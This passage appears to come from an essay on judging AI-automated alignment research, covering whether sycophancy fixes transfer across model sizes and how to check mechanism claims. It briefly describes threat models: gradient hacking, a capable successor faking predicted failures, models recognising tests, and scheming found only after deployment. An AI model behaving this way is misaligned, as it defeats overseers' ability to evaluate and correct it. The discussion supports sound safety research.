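If a method is supposed to work on language models of every size, its failure on one weaker model is enough to refute that claim. It is harder to infer from success on a weaker model that the method will work on a stronger one. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, DPO was extremely effective on their smallest model, with about two billion parameters, but the worst of the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results can also differ between models of similar size, as Gupta and colleagues found with Gemma and Llama.

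The methods in Chen and colleagues' study carried over to larger models, but those models were still far weaker than the agents that devised the methods. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real successor might undergo. Cotton-Barratt warns that the same question could arise with each new generation, because a method that worked before may not transfer.

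A mechanism claim helps here if it specifies what must stay the same. The author could test several model sizes, then predict the result for the next size before anyone trains it. A run of correct predictions would be better evidence than a single success, but it would not rule out a sudden change. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to influence its own training, known as gradient hacking. If that happened, all the research that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

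These experiments also measure model behaviour, so they partly bring back the problem of judging a successor by its outputs. They are more trustworthy on a small model that can't recognise a test, because it is unlikely to fake the expected result. A sound justification should also predict failures. For instance, consistency training should make a model keep some of its mistakes even when a user correctly objects, whereas a model acting only to look good would accept the correction. But a very capable successor might use the justification to fake the predicted failures too. The reviewer then has to rely on evidence from weaker models and on a judgement that the mechanism still holds in the stronger one.

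### Where developers can afford to be wrong

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the experimental part of the work because he thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Scientists built that record despite misjudging some ideas at first. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could recover from the mistake because they were free to keep testing.

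Developers have similar freedom with many current faults. If a developer's explanation of a sycophancy cure is wrong, they can train another small model in half an hour to test a different explanation. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because work on them was comparatively safe to automate. Their agents also reduced all ten faults together in week-long runs on larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. An explanation whose predictions keep proving correct in settings like these deserves more confidence than one that readers have only found persuasive.

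Developers have less of this freedom as the faults become rarer or more dangerous. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when a model works independently for days, so each attempt takes much longer, and there may be no benchmark for a fault that first appears in a new generation of models. If the fault is scheming, developers may learn that their explanation was wrong only after deploying the model.

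People can still practise the difficult judgements where mistakes do little harm. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that were solved too recently for the results to be in the agents' training data, or tasks that only experts can grade. Researchers could then measure how often non-experts reach the right conclusion, and whether a proposed way of checking the work helps them.
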